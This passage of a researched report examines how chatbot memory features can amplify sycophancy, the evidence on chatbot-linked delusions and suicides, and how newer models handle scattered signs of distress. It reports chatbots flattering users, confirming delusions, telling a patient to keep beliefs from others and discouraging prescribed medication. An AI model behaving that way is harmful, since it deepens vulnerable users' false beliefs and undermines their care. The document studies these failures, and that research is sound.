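A *saved fact* is a short note that the model writes during a chat, such as "User has discovered a code in stock prices". The product then adds the note to later chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users can ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, and deleting a chat does not delete the notes from it. A user could therefore delete the conversation in which a false belief grew and still start the next chat with that belief in the context window.

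A *user profile* is a longer summary of many past chats. OpenAI had not explained how ChatGPT's version worked when the security researcher Johann Rehberger investigated it in *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (Embrace The Red). According to Willison's *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), Rehberger found that ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary and inserts it into every new chat. Willison got ChatGPT to print his own profile, which covered his home town, his hobbies and the kind of answers he likes. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign with the name of his town. Willison had worried that a silly conversation might influence later ones too much, but he thought the profile was a sensible selection. A profile of the man with the code might describe him as an independent researcher who values encouragement.

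*Retrieval* searches old chats for passages related to the current message. If the man asks about "my code", the product may bring back part of the original conversation, including ChatGPT's praise. In January 2026, *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (Tom's Guide) reported that ChatGPT had become more reliable at finding specific details in past chats and now listed the chats it used as sources.

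### ChatGPT's memory and the dates of the cases

In February 2024, OpenAI began testing a ChatGPT feature that saved facts between conversations with a small group of users. It launched the feature that April and had extended it to free accounts by 5 September. On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on all of a user's past chats. At first only paying users got this, and Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reported that it was not available in the UK or the European Economic Area. On 3 June, free users began getting a lighter version that provided short-term continuity between chats. A later redesign, described in Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, added a summary that users can read and correct.

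The table compares these dates with the ChatGPT cases. "Unknown" means that the published accounts do not establish whether the user had memory on.

| User | End of the reported episode | Memory ChatGPT offered by then | The user's own setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Whittemore | February 2025 | Saved facts | Unknown |
| Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | Saved facts; past chats for paying users from 10 April | On, according to the lawsuit |
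| Alexander Taylor | 25 April 2025 | Saved facts; past chats for paying users | Unknown |
| Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks | May 2025 or soon after | Saved facts; past chats, at first only for paying users | Unknown |
| Zane Shamblin | July 2025 | Saved facts; past chats, in a lighter form for free users | Unknown |
| Joe Ceccanti | August 2025 | The same | Unknown, though the lawsuit blames the tracking of past conversations |
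| Stein-Erik Soelberg | August 2025 | The same | On, according to a press account |

OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats only a day before Adam Raine died, so that change cannot explain why ChatGPT advised him in March not to confide in his mother. Saved facts could have contributed, but judging that would require comparing the notes ChatGPT had stored about him by then with its replies.

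Knowing that a user had memory on does not show how much it mattered. Soelberg had it on, but he could also have described the supposed plot against him in each new chat. Jaswant Singh Chail asked his Replika chatbot, Sarai, whether it still loved him knowing that he was an assassin. His question included that fact, so the chatbot could have answered without remembering earlier conversations. Public accounts also do not make clear what Replika, Chai, Character.AI and Gemini carried over between conversations in the cases that involved them.

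### What OpenAI said about memory and sycophancy

In its 2 May 2025 account of the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. The company gave no figures or examples for either statement.

The absence of evidence is not very reassuring, because OpenAI had also admitted that it did not test for sycophancy before launches. Without such tests, the company was unlikely to know how memory affected sycophancy across millions of users.

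The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory, and OpenAI thought these might have contributed to the problem. The extension to past chats was a separate feature and remained available after the company withdrew the update. Willison was still complaining about it on 21 May.

### Two weeks of ordinary chats

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested memory with real conversations. The researchers asked 38 students at American colleges to use the study's chatbot, GPT-4.1 Mini, in place of their usual chatbots for about two weeks. Each student had a single continuous conversation and sent an average of 90 messages, mostly about everyday matters such as coursework, health and travel.

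The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice about a personal conflict. They adapted the requests from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's full conversation, or with a short memory profile that a language model had extracted from that conversation. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person asking had done something wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

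| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75% with a memory profile. For three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation, although it contained less information. The instructions may have caused this rather than the memories, because the researchers told the models to personalise their answers when given a profile but not when given the conversation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user.

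Some of the effect of a long conversation on sycophancy is unrelated to the user. When the researchers filled the context window with unrelated, computer-generated chats, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

A second test measured whether models adopt the user's view of the world, which is closer to what happens in a delusion. The students rated how well explanations of government policies matched their own politics. Explanations written with the student's conversation in the context window did not match better on average, but they did when the model had inferred the student's politics correctly. A model can easily infer the views of a user who has explained his theory at length.

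The study could not test the memory features of commercial products, because companies do not make them available to outside developers. It also did not involve delusions. Siding with a student in a quarrel is a less serious mistake than agreeing with someone's delusion that his mother is poisoning him.

### Memories that invite agreement

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with invented users. Each of their 200 sycophancy tests paired a list of 4 to 16 memories with a question that deserved an objective answer. For example, the memories might record that the user considers taxidermy honourable. The chatbot fails if he asks for advice about his lodge and it recommends mounted animals because of that belief.

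Each model answered every question three times, and a language model judge counted a failure if any of the three replies gave way to the user's beliefs. The median failure rate was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%, and GPT-4o's was 88%. Counting a failure when any one of three replies fails raises these rates, but the median was still about 87% when the judge considered only one reply.

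The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also made other models fail. These rates therefore show that memory can cause sycophancy in difficult cases, but not how often such cases arise in ordinary use.

The comparison with memory switched off is more informative. Five of the models answered the same 200 questions without memories and failed about 30% of the time on average. The true rate may be even lower, because the judge always saw the memories and could mistake a coincidence for agreement with a belief the model had never seen.

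The researchers also swapped memories between invented users on a sample of 50 questions. Failure rates fell from 59–100% with the original memories to 6–42% with another user's. Most of the failures therefore depended on what the memories contained, not just on the presence of extra text.

Limiting memory to relevant facts reduced sycophancy but removed most of the benefit of having memory. When the researchers let the models use only memories that closely resembled the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed 97% of the tests in which they needed a memory to give a good answer, up from 20%, which was almost the same as switching memory off.

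### How memory can lose a correction

A chatbot may contradict a user's claim and still store the claim without the contradiction. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues tested this with 598 questions on science, medicine and morality. For each question, they generated a short conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken view that pointed to a particular wrong answer. They then asked the question in a new chat.

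The researchers gave the model either the whole earlier conversation or the memories that a commercial system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Switched on science and medicine | Switched on moral questions |
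|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The other four models also became more sycophantic with memory. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2% with memories from Mem0.

Bensal and colleagues trace most of the problem to how the systems extract memories. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 short notes from each moral conversation, mainly recording what the user had said. Its rate was therefore almost the same whether the chatbot in the earlier conversation had supported the mistaken view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep kept more of what the chatbot had said, and criticism reduced its rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

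When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. This matters for delusions because a deluded user is unlikely to accept a correction. If a chatbot with this kind of memory told him that his theory was wrong and he disagreed, his next chat might begin with a note of the theory but not the objection. In a single long conversation, the objection would still be in the context window unless it had dropped out.

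When the earlier user had been right and the model wrong, memories from the same systems led the model to switch to the correct answer on 72–87% of the moral questions and 38–43% of the others. Memory seems to make a model follow the user's stored view, whether or not it is true.

The large effects are limited to moral questions, where a note about the user's values may look like an instruction to apply them. On exam questions in science and medicine, which have established answers, GPT-5.2 rarely abandoned a correct one. But a user's private theory has no established answer, so a model may defer more readily to a stored belief about it.

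The effect also appears avoidable. For GPT-5.2, replacing Mem0's notes with a summary that covered both sides of the conversation cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, without making the model worse at recalling facts. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced it only to 26.5%. The researchers did not test ChatGPT's own memory, which may behave differently from all three systems.

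### Harm without a memory feature

Thongbue Wongbandue's whole exchange with "Big sis Billie" would fit easily in one context window. Brooks's reality checks failed within a single conversation, so ChatGPT did not need memory from other conversations to repeat its approval, although such memory could have contributed.

The Belgian man who used Chai died in early 2023, about a year before OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT. His case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion without the features ChatGPT later added, but his six weeks with Eliza may still have had continuity. If the app kept all his messages to Eliza in one chat, recent ones could have remained in the context window without a separate memory feature.

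Users can also carry a belief or persona between chats themselves, as some in Moore's study did by pasting in text. Suppose a woman believes that a being called Orion speaks to her through a chatbot. She saves a page describing Orion's character and their history together, and pastes it at the start of each new chat. The model then has instructions for playing Orion, and she may take the familiar voice as proof that he has survived.

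Pasted text works much like a saved profile, except that the user writes or selects it. It could be more one-sided than a profile the product compiles, since she has no reason to include chats in which the chatbot doubted that Orion existed. Turning off memory would not stop her from pasting in old text, but it might help a user who does not realise that his old chats are influencing new ones.

Kirgis and colleagues also got harmful replies without memory in their simulated conversations. They used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't use or add to memory, so their results cannot show whether memory would have made the replies better or worse.

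Memory might sometimes help. A chatbot with access to a month of messages from an increasingly frightened user would have more reason to suggest help than one with access to only the latest message. OpenAI says that even with memory turned off, ChatGPT can still make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### An experiment that would isolate memory

The closest evidence on behaviour comes from the UK trial of personal advice. Participants were slightly more likely to report following GPT-4o's advice when it had been given information about them. But the researchers supplied that information, and each participant had only one conversation.

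A better experiment would randomly divide volunteers into three groups and give everyone the same number of turns over a month:

| Group | Arrangement of 600 turns | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 chats of 10 turns | Off |
| B | 60 chats of 10 turns | On |
| C | One chat of 600 turns | Off |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of memory, and comparing A with C would show the effect of keeping everything in one conversation. If B and C had similar results, limiting conversation length would achieve little unless the company also restricted memory.

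Researchers could avoid strengthening a dangerous delusion by asking healthy volunteers to develop a theory about a puzzle whose obvious solution is wrong. Participants would rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before, during and after the month-long study. At the end, each could bet part of a cash bonus on the theory, which would measure action as well as belief. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups.

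Participants need equal time with the chatbot to separate the effect of memory from the effect of time spent, but this would hide one possible harm. People may enjoy a chatbot more when it remembers them, and so use it more. A second version of the experiment could randomise who gets a chatbot with memory and let people chat as much as they liked.

Researchers could use simulated users to study delusions that are too dangerous to test on people. A program would send identical messages, ending with a plan to act, to the same model with memory on and with memory off. This would reveal differences in the chatbot's replies, but only the human trial could show whether those differences changed anyone's beliefs or actions.

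OpenAI may already have data for a rougher test. The April 2025 extension reached paying users in the United States before those in the UK, so the company could compare how often each group's chats showed signs of delusion before and after 10 April. The comparison would be clearest only for the two weeks before the sycophantic GPT-4o update began on 24 April, and that may be too little time for many delusions to develop.

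## How common is the harm, and does the chatbot cause it?

Nobody has reliably measured how many people develop a chatbot-reinforced delusion, or how many users die by suicide because of a chatbot. The published figures are for related groups, such as users whose messages contain warning signs or patients whose doctors happened to mention ChatGPT in their notes. Clinical reports suggest that a chatbot can contribute to a first psychotic episode, but the patients they describe were also under stress, short of sleep or taking drugs.

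### What the published figures count

The most widely quoted estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes ChatGPT users in a typical week. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyses reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. In Denmark, Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of everyone who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025.

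| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07%, or about 560,000 of 800 million |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, or about 1.2 million |
| Human Line Project | Reports of harm that people chose to send in | 237 received, 185 usable, 102 describing delusions |
| Danish records | Psychiatric patients whose notes suggest that a chatbot may have harmed them | 38 of 53,974 |

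OpenAI's figures are based on what users write, regardless of how ChatGPT replies. A man with long-standing schizophrenia who describes his fears to ChatGPT could count towards the 0.07% even if ChatGPT urges him to call his doctor. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the figure does not separate delusions linked to AI from other psychosis, and that nobody outside OpenAI has validated it.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases. It gave no error rates with its estimate, but a hypothetical example shows how much they could matter. If the system detected 80% of users who were psychotic or manic and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, it would flag 0.07% of all users when only 0.025% had either condition. About 400,000 of the 560,000 flagged users would be false alarms. The true share could also be higher than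 0.07%, because some people hide their symptoms or don't discuss them with a chatbot.

A weekly figure is also hard to convert into a yearly one. The yearly share would still be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.6% if different people did each week.

Newer figures are counts of conversations instead of users. Sharma and colleagues calculate from their study of Claude that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. One user could account for many of these conversations, and most of the users involved may never have come to believe anything false.

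The Human Line Project's reports cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many people had similar experiences and didn't write in. They are more useful for showing who was affected. About 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but this is probably too low because the form for relatives and others didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. The figure was 9% in their reports and 55% among people writing about themselves. The raters suspected a new mental illness in 45% of all reports, although they often disagreed (kappa 0.35). Four reports described a death by suicide and five described harm to others.

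In the reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its most sycophantic version of GPT-4o and extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats. But ChatGPT was also gaining users, and the survey opened that August, when press coverage was heavy and people could easily remember events from the spring and summer.

The Danish team searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two of the researchers judged that a chatbot might have harmed 38 of the patients. Eleven of these 38 had delusions, six were suicidal or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as to understand their symptoms or to have company.

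In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases, as he says. But the 38 may also include patients whom a chatbot did not harm, because the researchers counted cases in which the chatbot *potentially* contributed to symptoms. A patient could qualify because his delusion was about a chatbot.

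*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in one year. She found that a chatbot had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crime. Even if these defendants were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. A psychologist in Tennessee had seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI.

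### How many users would die by suicide anyway?

With hundreds of millions of users, many would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. In the United States, about 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Many countries have lower rates, so 10 in 100,000 is a reasonable round figure for ChatGPT's users worldwide. For 800 million weekly users, the calculation is:

800,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 deaths a year

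That is about 1,500 deaths a week. The American rate would give 112,000 a year, and a rate of 5 in 100,000 would give 40,000. The right figure depends on the users' ages and countries, but all three estimates are far larger than the number of deaths in the lawsuits and press reports.

Because these people used ChatGPT weekly, many would have used it shortly before they died. If one in 20 had told it about suicidal thoughts, about 4,000 families a year could find such a conversation after a death. Some of those conversations would contain terrible replies, even if no reply had ever changed what a user did.

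Counting deaths among users therefore cannot show whether chatbots cause suicide. If ChatGPT caused 2,000 deaths a year and prevented none, the total would be 82,000 instead of 80,000. If it caused 2,000 and prevented 5,000, the total would be 77,000. But a small error in the assumed suicide rate would change the total more than either effect, since 9 in 100,000 gives 72,000 deaths and 11 in 100,000 gives 88,000. A low number of publicised cases also does not rule out that chatbots cause suicides, because 2,000 extra deaths would be very hard to notice among 80,000.

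Comparing heavy users with other people can also mislead. In an invented population of a million people, chatbots have no effect. One person in ten is severely lonely, and these people are three times as likely as others to use chatbots heavily.

| Group | Heavy users | Everyone else | Suicides per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely lonely | 30,000 | 70,000 | 46 |
| Not severely lonely | 90,000 | 810,000 | 6 |
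| Suicides per 100,000 a year | 16.0 | 9.2 | 10 overall |

Suppose heavy chatbot users die by suicide 74% more often than everyone else, purely because more of them are lonely. A researcher who had measured loneliness could compare lonely heavy users with other lonely people and find no difference in suicide rates. Illness, unemployment and bereavement could also make chatbots look harmful when they aren't, and researchers can adjust only for factors that someone has recorded.

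### The clinical reports

Clinicians can learn little about what happened to any one patient from population figures, but more from the patient's history and chat log.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional treated by psychiatrists at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). She had never had psychosis or mania, but had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she took a prescription stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself.

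During another sleepless night, she pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

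Three months later she relapsed, after going back to using ChatGPT heavily. Her outpatient psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling by air. Any of these could explain the relapse, so it isn't a clean test of the chatbot's role. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" than the earlier model. If that was true, the relapse is slightly weaker evidence that agreement from the chatbot was to blame.

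In August 2026, Danish psychiatrists, including Østergaard, published a case with fewer other explanations. The patient was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He had been using ChatGPT for his master's thesis. About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded around 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and he began to write to ChatGPT much more.

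Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently confirmed these beliefs, linked them to the news, and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament and contacted several politicians. His family then took him to a psychiatric emergency department. The eventual diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

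He took no illicit drugs, and his smartwatch generally recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, so two common triggers are unlikely. But he was under severe stress. A close relative was dying, both of his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill, and he had a thesis to finish. First manic episodes often begin in early adulthood, and a lack of earlier episodes does not rule out a recurring illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full time, which is encouraging, but it is too soon to rule out bipolar disorder.

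The patient believes that the illness would never have happened without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists write that they fully agree, though they concede that they cannot know what would have happened otherwise. Their log is strong evidence that ChatGPT sustained the delusions, but a single case cannot support their confidence that he would have stayed well without it.

Drugs are the more likely cause in a third case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT praised his supposed awakening and played down the possibility of mania, even after he arrived at hospital. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, and he initially refused it, citing a chatbot's advice. His doctors call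 the chatbot's contribution to his illness speculative. But his refusal delayed treatment for an illness he already had, which is evidence of a different kind of harm.

### Four ways to read the same case

Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists, calls the relationship between chatbots and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Sarma considers three possibilities: a chatbot might trigger an illness that would not otherwise have occurred, it might make an existing illness worse, or heavy chatbot use might itself be a symptom. Nielsen and Osler emphasise a fourth, that the chatbot gives the delusion its subject. The table compares the four possibilities.

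| Reading | What would have happened without the chatbot | What researchers should find if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot starts the illness | The person would have stayed well | More first episodes among users than among similar non-users, beginning after heavy use |
| It worsens the illness | The person would have been less ill, or ill later | Earlier, longer or more severe episodes when the chatbot agrees with the patient |
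| It shapes the content | The person would have been just as ill, with a different delusion | More delusions about AI, but no more episodes and no worse ones |
| The illness increases use | The person would have been just as ill and found another outlet | Symptoms that begin before use rises |

More than one explanation can apply to the same person, as when a man turns to a chatbot because he is ill and the chatbot then talks him out of treatment.

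The Danish student's case is the best fit for the view that a chatbot can start the illness. Simulations of sycophancy also show how agreement could make even a careful reasoner certain of something false, but they don't show that this happens to patients. Nielsen and Osler object that, with so many people using chatbots, clinics should be seeing far more psychosis if chatbots could produce it in healthy people.

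Their objection is evidence against a large effect but not a small one. Suppose 25 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. The Danish region in the records study has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so it would have about 350 new patients a year. If chatbots raised that number by 5%, it would have about 18 more. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 19 from one year to the next, so the local hospitals probably wouldn't notice the increase. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 10,000 extra patients a year.

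The reading that the chatbot worsens an existing illness is the best supported of the three in which it affects the user. The man who refused his antipsychotic had a documented illness, and the transcript contains advice that plainly conflicted with his care. This reading also assumes less, because the chatbot only has to prolong or intensify an illness that began for another reason.

A chatbot may shape the content of a delusion without causing the illness. Nielsen and Osler trace delusions about machines back to a case published in 1810, in which James Tilly Matthews believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Few people would conclude that looms made him ill, and ChatGPT may likewise not have caused the illness of a patient who believes it is testing her. But the content of a delusion can affect other people's safety. If a chatbot persuades an already psychotic man that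 his mother is the enemy, she is in more danger than if he feared a foreign government, even though he is no more ill.

**Increasing use.** Heavy chatbot use could be a sign that someone is becoming ill rather than the cause. Sarma has a patient who takes many showers when he is becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. People also turn to chatbots because they are already in distress. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used them for mental health. In the Raine case, OpenAI relies partly on this reading when it argues that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, but that claim is equally compatible with the second reading.

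### Evidence that could separate the four readings

The easiest first step is to check whether symptoms began before chatbot use increased. Researchers could compare dated chat logs with when relatives first noticed symptoms, and use phone records and smartwatches to find out when sleep began to suffer. If use usually rose only after the first symptoms, it would be hard to argue that chatbots often start the illness. Finding that use rose first would be less decisive, because early symptoms can go unnoticed for months.

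UCSF and Stanford have planned a study that compares patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. It could show whether patients recovered more slowly when a chatbot had agreed with their delusions. It would be less able to show whether chatbots start illnesses, because it would include no heavy users who stayed well, and neither did Moore's study of chat logs.

Researchers could also test whether a chatbot causes harm by studying changes to the product. When a company makes a chatbot more sycophantic overnight, its users do not suddenly become lonelier or more prone to psychosis. If hospital admissions then rose among those users but not among users of other chatbots, the change would be a plausible cause. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was such a change, but it lasted only a few days, and hospitals rarely recorded which chatbot a patient used.

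Random assignment would control for loneliness and earlier illness, because both would be about equally common in each group. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. The researchers blocked access to more than 30 assistants. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

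Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. Those who stopped also met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, although only 442 people answered that survey, and those from the two-week group were more likely to answer. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

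The trial gives little support to the idea that hours of use are the main factor. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who had used AI for more hours a day did not. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or wider psychological well-being, and did not report on psychosis.

Another trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), had people use a chatbot instead of abstaining from one. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Together, the two trials suggest that a few weeks of ordinary use, or of abstaining, makes little or no difference to the average person. They cannot rule out serious harm to a few people, or harm that takes months to develop. In the Human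 Line Project's reports, affected people had typically used a chatbot for about a year.

Surveys cover longer periods, but they again have the problem that people choose for themselves whether to use chatbots. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites survey data linking more use with worse mental health, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds a similar correlation for compulsive or dependent use. Three of the four readings predict such a correlation, though the one about content may not.

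A trial large enough to measure psychosis directly is hardly feasible. Suppose heavy use doubled the risk of a first episode from 25 to 50 in 100,000 a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need to follow about 94,000 people in each group for a year. In a trial of people at high risk, the only ethical option would be to offer some of them help using a chatbot less. Researchers are therefore more likely to find an answer in health records and dated logs than in trials.

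### Should there be a separate diagnosis?

Au Yeung and colleagues set out the arguments for and against recognising AI-associated psychosis as a distinct condition. A recognised name could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers shared criteria for counting cases, and put pressure on companies. The World Health Organization raised awareness of gaming disorder, which clinicians might otherwise have overlooked, by including it in its diagnostic manual in 2018. Supporters can also argue that the experience is new, because a chatbot can help create the delusion.

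Opponents reply that a diagnosis should group patients who need similar treatment. Nielsen and Osler distinguish a delusion's content, or subject, from its form, such as persecution or grandeur. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which need different care. Grouping patients by chatbot involvement would also combine people who need different care. ChatGPT gave grandiose praise to both the man who took psilocybin and the Danish student, but the man needed to avoid drugs and the student had never used them.

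Existing diagnostic categories may be enough. Nielsen and Osler suggest that many reported cases resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly and clear within days or weeks. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since most people in press reports have no published diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues add that a new label could increase stigma, and might change the condition if people learn to interpret their experiences through a term they have read online or heard from a chatbot.

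The opponents of a separate diagnosis have the better argument for now, because it would imply a cause that nobody has established. Most of the benefits are also available without one. Au Yeung and colleagues propose two measures that would work with any diagnosis. They suggest that doctors take a "technological history", asking patients which chatbots they use, whether they use them at night, whether they think the chatbots are conscious, and how they react when they stop. They also suggest adapting the system through which British doctors and patients report side effects of medicines.

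The Danish student's treatment shows why such questions can matter. He told the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but the staff did not pursue it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about delusions and chatbots and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full chat log and saw for the first time how grandiose the delusions had been. This helped settle the diagnosis of a manic episode, an established psychiatric category.

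## Have newer models, product limits and laws reduced the harm?

Newer models respond better than GPT-4o in several tests, but nobody has shown that fewer users now develop delusions or come to harm. Most of the models in a November 2026 study still responded too weakly when a user mentioned warning signs one at a time. Companies have restricted who can use some chatbots and for how long, and American states have passed laws, but there is hardly any evidence of the effects of these measures.

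### Old and new models in the same test

The best evidence of improvement comes from giving an old model and a new one the same test. In the simulations by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites another comparison, by Wei and colleagues, in which simulated users hinted at suicide through cultural references over 15 turns. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%, so GPT-5 did better but still failed to mention the risk in most of its replies.

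The developers themselves report larger gains. OpenAI says GPT-5's compliance with the company's rules for responding to delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

These figures describe models from 2025, and the companies' claims about later models are vaguer. In October 2026 OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that newer models were better at identifying situations that need urgent attention, and Anthropic says its recent models give more weight to earlier conversations. Peart and her co-authors object that OpenAI's figures come from conversations in which users state their distress clearly, which people often don't do.

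### Warning signs spread over a conversation

Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested this objection with three community mental health support workers from London. They wrote a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as replying to a friend or cooking with the few ingredients they have. They then added five remarks that suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For example, a depressed user might mention in passing that he is sleeping badly, has no appetite and can't concentrate.

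In one version, the user made all five remarks in the message at turn 21. In the other, the user made one remark at each of turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026, using nine scenarios that covered the three problems at three levels of seriousness.

The reply at turn 21 was graded on a five-step scale: ignoring the distress, offering only empathy, gently suggesting support, firmly telling the user to get support, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers independently decided how strong the reply should be in each scenario. A model met the standard if its reply was at least as strong as the lower of their two answers.

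| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations but met the standard in only 3%. The support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 met the standard just as rarely and suggested support less than half as often as GPT-5.5. In 57% of the conversations with scattered signs, it did not acknowledge the distress at all.

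Both versions of the conversation had 21 turns, so length cannot explain why the models responded more weakly when the signs were scattered. They did so because they had to connect remarks from different parts of the conversation. The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were scattered. Only one accepted a weaker reply, and only in one scenario.

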